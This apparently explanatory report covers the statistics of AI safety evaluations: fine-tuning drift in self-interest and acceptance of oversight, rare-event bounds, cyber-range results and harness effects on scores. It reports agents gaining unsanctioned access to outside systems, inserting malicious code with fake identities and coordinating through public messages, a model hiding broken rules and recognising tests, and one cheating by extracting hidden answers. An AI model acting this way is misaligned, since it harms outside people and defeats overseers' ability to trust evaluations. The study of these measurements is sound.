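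To produce the changes, Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) copies of both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying only the share of subtly harmful answers. He used the copy of each model trained only on correct advice as the baseline, because any further training can change a model. Correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. If he had used the original models as the baseline, these drops would have looked like effects of the harmful advice.

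For the null test, Kaplan ran every prompt twice on each of 40 combinations of model version and setting. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate. It excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. Inconsistent grading accounted for 2 to 16% of the variance, and when the grader scored 600 replies again, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better grader would. This holds for noise but not for systematic error, which rerunning the same grader can't reveal, as Messing's comparison of judges showed. For example, Kaplan's grader for medical advice flagged only 77% of the answers known to be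 harmful.

The minimum detectable change varied widely between configurations given the same questions. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Rates near 100% are less noisy, and Qwen gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time when it reasons, compared with about 85% when it doesn't and about 63% for Llama. To detect a 5-point change in the noisier configurations, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. For the harmful requests, the minimum detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

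A test with a small minimum detectable change can still miss changes inside the model. When nearly every answer is aligned, the score is steady partly because it has little room to move. Kaplan also had another model rate the replies from 1 to 7 to try to detect subtler changes, but with reasoning on, 97% of the baseline's replies already scored 7.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

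The table gives the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

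At 75% harmful advice, Qwen's answers with reasoning on had changed by about 1 point, with an equivalence bound of 2.9 points, which is a precise null result. With reasoning off, the same weights gave an aligned answer 30 points less often than the baseline. The model's medical advice followed the same pattern, with 2% of answers harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

The bound is correct, but only for the configuration Kaplan tested. Asking more questions with reasoning on would have tightened the bound without revealing the 30-point change. A customer who shortens or switches off reasoning to save money is using a configuration the test did not cover.

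Even with reasoning on, the 2.9-point bound is a little too tight. Kaplan ran some of the versions on different servers, and the original model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers. The bound doesn't include this variation, and adding all of it would raise the bound to about 6 points. Some of the server effect may be noise, since it nearly disappeared when he set aside replies that took no clear position.

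The null result for 25% harmful advice with reasoning off is much weaker. The estimated change of −4.7 points was not significant, but the equivalence bound was 9.2 points. Since the higher doses produced a steady decline, the change is probably real, but the test was too small to confirm it.

A little reasoning removed most of the effect. Kaplan limited how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Qwen could write before its answer. At 75% harmful advice, aligned answers fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. In an experiment that replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence, the fall was 15 points with this filler, 23 with nothing and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Whether filler helps is uncertain, because only one of the four comparisons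 between filler and no reasoning was significant.

It is not clear why reasoning has this effect. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the model's original safety training. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached a bad answer in its reasoning and then gave a good one for show. At 75% harmful advice, its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. He proposes repeating the training with examples that include reasoning, which would test the first explanation directly.

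Measurements inside the model also suggest that the training had an effect. Kaplan used published software to track how far the model's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with seeking power. At 75% harmful advice, it had moved 71% as far as at 100%, and the model's self-interest answers with reasoning off had also shifted 71% as far. These readings are sensitive but hard to interpret on their own. Training on correct advice moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the model's answers on self-interest any less aligned.

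A null result also applies only to the behaviour measured. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, as though the original Qwen had written them. Its self-interest score changed by less than 1 point, with a bound of 2.5. But the model often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none after correct examples. The harmful examples had changed how it responded, although the answers it finished were as aligned as before.

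Other researchers have found null results that did not hold outside the tested conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common methods meant to prevent harmful training data from making a model misbehave more broadly. After these methods were used, models could behave well on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data.

Reasoning doesn't always make answers safer, so testing only with it off would not solve the problem. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared four small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. All four gave a higher share of unsafe answers with reasoning on, with one rising from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the increase in the largest model was not quite significant. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made mid-sized ones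 safer. Both studies tested answers to harmful requests, not drift after training, but they show that results from one setting can't replace results from the other.

We don't know how far Kaplan's numbers generalise. Both models are small, he produced the drift deliberately, and for most doses he trained only one copy. He calculated the equivalence bounds after the experiments and had not formally fixed a margin beforehand. The prompts looked like tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise one. Kaplan is the sole author, and the study is a first version that has not yet been peer reviewed. Someone else needs to repeat it, preferably on larger models and on the ordinary changes that providers make. The conclusion about configurations depends less on the exact numbers, because a single case is enough to show that a test can give a null result with reasoning on even when there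 is a large change with reasoning off.

### When an average conceals a change

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader pilot with 47 questions on seven traits. He compared the original Qwen with copies trained on all-correct and all-harmful advice, with reasoning on. The harmful copy's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval for the change of −8.2 to +2.4. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the evidence for the second fall was borderline.

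This is likely whenever a change is concentrated in a few traits. If one of seven equally weighted traits falls by 18 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only 2.6 points. Rises in some traits can also cancel falls in others. Kaplan's earlier study found a similar problem with output quality. Storing a model's weights at 3-bit precision lowered ratings by 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems and by 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics problems.

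Changes can also cancel out within a single test. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models. In 145 of them, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. This doesn't prove that compression changed the models' behaviour, because the same model's results can also vary between runs. In Kaplan's earlier study, an unmodified model attempted 40 hard problems twice and got the same result, right or wrong, on only 31 of them.

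Testing each trait separately avoids the averaging but raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With seven independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, that chance is 30%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by seven and use the result as the threshold for each trait. This raises the minimum detectable change from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.5, so keeping the original sensitivity would take about 60% more questions.

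Kaplan instead used the pilot to choose the two traits that had changed most, then wrote new questions for them and based his reported results on the new questions. This leaves more questions for each chosen trait, but a real change in one of the other five could go unnoticed.

### Why large effects shrink when measured again

On the new questions, self-interest fell by about 12 points instead of 18, and acceptance of oversight fell by 3 points instead of about 16. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose an effect because it looked large. Each estimate combines the true effect with chance, and chance is likely to have inflated the largest of several estimates. On new questions, chance is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

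The drop from 18 to 12 is not strong evidence of this by itself. The pilot's estimate was imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points, and the new estimate, with an interval from 8 to 17, lies well inside that range. The two estimates differ by only about one standard error, so chance variation between samples would also explain the drop.

Selecting results because they are significant also exaggerates the estimated change. In the example with 500 questions per version, an estimate has to reach 3.7 points to be significant. If the true change is 2 points, every significant estimate in the right direction must be at least about 1.9 times the true change. In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) measured this exaggeration in simulated clinical trials. Significant results overstated a medium-sized effect by an average of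 13% at 80% power, 41% at 50% power and 78% at 30% power.

A test on a short record usually misses a modest change, and when it does detect one, it overestimates its size. The fresh sample used to check a striking drop should therefore be larger than the first estimate suggests. If Kaplan had planned his main study to detect an 18-point fall, he would have used fewer than half the questions needed to detect a 12-point fall with the same power.

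## What a handful of rare events can show

Serious misbehaviour is often so rare that an evaluator sees it once or twice in hundreds of runs, or never. The usual standard errors are unreliable for counts this small, but the evaluator can calculate the relevant probabilities exactly.

### When nothing has happened

Suppose a model completes n independent runs without misbehaving. If it misbehaves in a share p of runs over the long term, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

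(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If no events occur in n runs, we can't rule out rates up to about 3/n at 95% confidence.

If a model produces no events in n runs, the upper limit on its event rate is about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 runs and 0.1% after 3,000. Kaplan's two rates of misaligned answers, 0.4% and 0.9%, are both below 1%, so 300 clean runs cannot rule out either. A model with the lower rate has a 30% chance of producing no events in 300 runs, and one with the higher rate has a 7% chance. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 incidents in a million uses. A single event raises the limit from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two events raise it to 6.3/n.

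By the same calculation, a tester needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs at rate p. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model sometimes broke a rule and then hid the fact. Monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At a rate of one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a case. With 100,000 transcripts, the chance would be less than 10%.

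Anthropic tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before giving staff wide access to it. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during internal use. Anthropic says this was partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare, and partly because the test did not push the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work.

More runs would not have solved the second problem. The rule of three applies only to the conditions tested, and it assumes that the tester recognises every event. If reviewers catch only half of the events, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. External testers also found no unprompted attempts by Mythos Preview to undermine AI safety research, but the system card advises caution about this result. In one experiment, the model distinguished real use from the testers' imitations with 78% accuracy, so it may have recognised the tests and behaved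 differently.

### Comparing two small counts

Suppose a developer records no incidents of some kind in one quarter and five in the next, with equal use and equally careful monitoring. If the underlying rate has not changed, each incident was equally likely to fall in either quarter, so the probability that all five would fall in the same quarter is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. This is the two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the rate has not changed. With six incidents it is about 0.03, so a rise from zero must reach six incidents to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

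If the first quarter had one incident, the second would need eight for the rise to be statistically significant. If the first had two, the second would need ten, and if the first had three, the second would need twelve.

Even when a change is statistically significant, its size can be very uncertain. If no incidents are followed by six, the 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one starts at 1.2 and has no upper limit, so the rate may have risen by only a fifth. Two incidents followed by eight suggest that the rate has quadrupled, but the interval runs from a slight fall to a 39-fold rise.

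The precision of these comparisons depends much more on the number of events than on the number of runs. By Kaplan's figure, telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 replies per version, which gives expected counts of 16 and 36 events. The standard error of a rare-event count is roughly its square root, so the standard error of the difference is √(16 + 36), or 7.2. The expected gap of 20 is 2.8 times that, which is the ratio needed for 80% power. An exact test is slightly more conservative and needs about 10% more replies. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about 40,000 replies per version to collect the same 16 and 36 events.

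### Three finishes in ten, then six

Small counts also occur when each test is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for them to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

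Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce this difference. Nine of the 20 attempts finished. If the checkpoints were equally good, every set of 9 attempts would be equally likely to be the ones that finished. There are 167,960 such sets, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the earlier checkpoint has three finishes or fewer. Differences at least as large in the other direction are equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

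The success rate doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It would have been significant only if the newer checkpoint had finished at least 9 of its 10 attempts. The test was also unlikely to detect a real improvement of this size. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 50 attempts per checkpoint.

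Results from a second range strengthen the case. The newer checkpoint finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, while Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives 0 of 10 for all other models. If that includes the earlier checkpoint, the p-value for this range alone is 0.21. A single exact test can combine both ranges by holding the totals on each fixed and calculating how often chance would give the earlier checkpoint three or fewer of the twelve finishes. The two-sided p-value is 0.07. This is suggestive, but it rests on a decision to combine the ranges after seeing the results.

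Recording how many steps each attempt completed would add information, because a count of finishes treats an attempt that stops at step 28 the same as one that stops at step 3. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The blogger pointestimate notes in *How good is Mythos?* that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best attempt. The first completion of the range therefore did not require a large jump in ability.

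Comparing steps would help more if attempts varied less. Suppose the standard deviation between attempts is 6 steps. With ten attempts per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference in averages is 6 × √(2/10), or 2.7 steps, and the minimum detectable change is about 7.5. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps, so the average could rise by at most 10. Each step also depends on the one before it, so one difficult step can stop many attempts. A model that learns to pass that step may gain many steps without having improved much elsewhere.

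Results on other tasks can help more than a more detailed score on the same task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. The earlier checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the benchmarks it had been tested on. The newer one was well ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. These results are better evidence that the model improved between checkpoints than the three extra finishes are.

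### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the newer checkpoint is better, which Fisher's test does not. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate was before the attempts. For each rate, it then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed result. These products, scaled to add up to 1, form the posterior.

Under the simplest prior, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for each checkpoint. After k successes in n attempts, the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 33% for the earlier checkpoint and 58% for the newer one. The probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90%.

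This sounds much more conclusive than a p-value of 0.37, partly because of the prior, which makes strange assumptions about two checkpoints of one model. It treats their success rates as independent and gives a 49% chance, before any attempts, that the rates differ by more than 30 points.

A more sceptical analyst might start with a 50% chance that the checkpoints have exactly the same rate, and spread the other 50% over different rates as before. The observed counts are only 1.16 times as probable if the rates differ as if they are the same, so the probability of no difference falls only from 50% to 46%. The newer checkpoint now has a 48% chance of being better and a 5% chance of being worse.

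The same counts give 90% under one reasonable-looking prior and 48% under another, so a report of a Bayesian result from ten attempts should show the result under several priors. With enough attempts, the results under these priors would converge.

For rare events, evaluators often want to use data from an earlier version of the model. With a flat prior, 300 runs without an incident put the upper 95% limit on the incident rate at 1%, the same as the rule of three. If an earlier version had 2 incidents in 1,000 runs, and the evaluator counts those runs as though they came from the new version, the limit falls to about 0.5%. But this assumes that the new version behaves like the old one, which is often what the test is meant to check. A compromise is to give the old runs less weight, for example by counting each as a tenth of a run, and to show how the result changes with the weight.

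### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The calculations so far assume that one event does not make another more likely. This is often false for incidents involving AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had used their internet access against real people and organisations. AISI's August *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

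| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Once the agent had started, further actions were likely. The number of actions also depends on how long the episode lasted and how investigators divided it up, so counting runs is a better way to estimate how often such behaviour begins.

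The uncertainty depends heavily on whether actions or runs are treated as independent. If all 19 actions were independent, the standard error of the count would be √19, or 4.4. Suppose instead that one Mythos 5 run contained nine actions, the other eight contained one each, and one further run contained the remaining two. The standard error, calculated from the squares of the counts per run, would then be √(9² + 8 × 1² + 2²), or 9.6, which is more than twice as large.

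Counting actions rather than runs also affects comparisons between models. If each action were independent, 17 actions in 43 runs against 2 in 35 would give a p-value well below 0.01. Counting runs with at least one action gives 9 of 43 against 1 of 35, with a p-value of about 0.02 by Fisher's test. Mythos 5's rate was 21% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Suppose four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that showed this behaviour only continued what earlier runs had started. Without those four, the comparison is 5 of 39 for Mythos 5 against 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the p-value rises to 0.20. The evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to this behaviour therefore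 depends on how many of its runs started the behaviour without help.

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows the same problem on a larger scale. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces how OpenAI agents typically came across an unsanctioned message board and then joined the attack. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety group whose chief scientist took part in the investigation, describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. In an estimate of how often such attacks begin, this counts as one event, however many agents took part. The number of agents matters for estimating how likely an agent is to join once it has found the board.

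### When use grows or people start looking

The number of incidents on record depends on more than the model's behaviour. On average, it equals

number of runs × rate per run × probability that someone notices.

The number of runs is the exposure. If use had tripled between the quarters in the example of no incidents followed by six, and the rate per run had stayed the same, each incident would have had a 3/4 chance of falling in the second quarter. All six would fall there 18% of the time, so the rise, which was significant with equal use, would no longer be significant.

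The last factor, the probability that an event is noticed, changed sharply in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Willison (2026) dates the earliest to April and quotes Anthropic's finding that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

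The review used an automated search of 141,006 transcripts but missed a set of relevant ones. Anthropic found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Searching it revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

A plot of these incidents by disclosure date would show none before July 2026 and four soon afterwards, but the earliest occurred in January. The total rose from three to four because Anthropic searched more transcripts, so the increase does not show whether its models were becoming more dangerous. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour and may add older incidents to the record. It has stated that there is no clear sign of such activity outside testing, but we cannot calculate a rate from that without knowing how much ordinary use anyone has examined.

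An estimated rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted as exposure. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts by the time it found the fourth incident, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts may have offered no opportunity for an incident, so the lower rate is not evidence that the models are safer. The most relevant exposure would be the number of runs in which a model had internet access that it was not supposed to have.

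The Next Web also reports that all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The interval above assumes the incidents were independent, so it is too narrow if a fault in that partner's environments made all of them possible. If the partner fixed the fault, a year without incidents would show that the fix had worked, but it would be little evidence of whether later models would attack outside systems if they could reach them.

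Counts of software vulnerabilities are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, which may have been better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their software with the model, and Epoch AI says earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with a similar budget.

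An analyst can distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in searching by applying the same search to old and new records. Anthropic's fourth incident shows that a search of old transcripts can still find incidents if the developer has kept them. The analyst should then date each incident by when it happened and divide the number in each period by the number of runs in which one could have happened. She can estimate how likely the search is to find an incident by planting known examples among the transcripts. If it finds 15 of 20, it probably misses about a quarter of similar incidents, though with only 20 examples the true share missed could be from about 9% to 49%.

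### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below some limit. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. Their method uses information that a count of failures leaves out.

A prompt that gets a safe reply may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one, called its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate this by sampling many replies to the same prompt, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the model. Two prompts that each drew a refusal might have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a thousand. The second prompt is much more informative about what could go wrong in wide use.

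Small probabilities can add up even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 86%. But probabilities usually vary a lot between prompts, and the riskiest prompts often account for most of the total risk. A larger set is likely to include a prompt riskier than any in a smaller one, so a forecast for the larger set has to estimate how quickly the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

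Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the share S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For a deployment of n prompts, they read off the score that one in n prompts would exceed and convert it back into a probability.

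Suppose the line implies that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1 in 178 (10⁻²·²⁵), and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 49.

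The justification comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the distribution of ordinary values looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line. They also assume that the ten highest scores in the test are far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

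Both assumptions affect the forecast. In the example, the highest probability rose tenfold with ten times as many prompts, and someone could instead have assumed that this pattern would continue. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have a probability of 1 in 10, about five times the other forecast. Both rules fit the two starting points equally well.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 prompts per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the actual highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

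For the worst prompt, the new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the new method did so in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

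The advantage was larger for forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a fixed danger level that none had reached in the test. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4 for the baseline. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts of the chance of at least one harmful reply had an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful replies. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

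The researchers also tested whether system prompts could make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Across all the questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average errors were 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but its advantage over the baseline there was small.

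The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. That may not hold if attackers adapt to the model's refusals or if users find new applications for it. A kind of attack absent from the test could have much higher elicitation probabilities than the line predicts. The forecasts also have no error bars, although ten points determine the line and another set of test prompts could give a different slope. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, so extending the line to billions of prompts assumes that it still holds at that scale.

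Applying the method to agents would be harder. The harmful behaviour may take hundreds of steps, so there is no single sentence whose probability a developer can calculate. Estimating the behaviour's probability by repetition means running the whole task many times. One attempt at an AISI range can use 100 million tokens. At that rate, even 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks would require a trillion.

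## When the measurement changes and the model does not

A difference between two test results can be far too large for chance to explain and still come from the test itself. If an evaluator changes the questions, the software that runs the model, the scoring rule or the grader between sessions, the measured difference is

true change + shift from the new procedure + noise.

Collecting more samples reduces noise but does not remove the effect of a changed measurement procedure. Suppose a new procedure raises the rate of acceptable answers by 3 points and the model has not changed. With 500 questions per version and a rate near 90%, the evaluator would report a significant change about a third of the time. With 5,000 questions per version, this would happen more than 99% of the time. A null test does not reveal the problem either, because both of its samples go through the same procedure.

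### A test made only of primes

In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. These changes were far too large to be chance, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime.

After Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out, Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2023 and added 500 composite numbers. On the mixture, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. That seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version almost always guessed "prime".

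The two teams used different composites. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 pass that filter. Chen and colleagues sampled uniformly from all composites in the range, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84% on the mixture of primes and composites. We don't know that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but its 84% score is not good evidence that it could test for primes.

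The study's programming result had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems to the judge at LeetCode, a programming practice site. The share it accepted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor had overlooked that the judge tested whether programs were correct. According to a reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology, the site that carries their critique, the revised paper found that with the marks removed, GPT-4 improved from 50% to 70%.

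With 50 problems, that rise is borderline (p = 0.07 by Fisher's test). The fall was highly significant and reflected a change in behaviour, as the June version no longer followed the prompt's instruction to return only code. This matters to a customer whose software runs the replies directly, but it is weak evidence about programming skill.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. Its score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the benchmark published two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

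Both scores came from the same model. The main difference was the harness, the software that presents the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
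| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but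 ARC Prize found an even larger gap in its own runs with Astra.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including its publisher, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 37 of the 92 points in that comparison therefore came from Astra's more favourable set-up. The other 55 points are still a very large improvement.

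The gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, so no fixed number of points converts a score from one to the other. The gap changes with effort partly because the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that they have little room to vary.

Each score is correct for its own configuration, which includes the harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. A comparison over time needs the same harness throughout. Even then, a generic harness could understate progress if newer models depend more on features the harness lacks.

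An old model's score can also change after publication. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI altered five figures on its launch page for Astra. One revision raised the older model Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure used a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell with Sol. The revision makes Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller, although neither model had changed.

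### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In June 2026, METR (2026) derived three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of attempts, because the model had often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

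| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It cheats six times, and without cheating it succeeds twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

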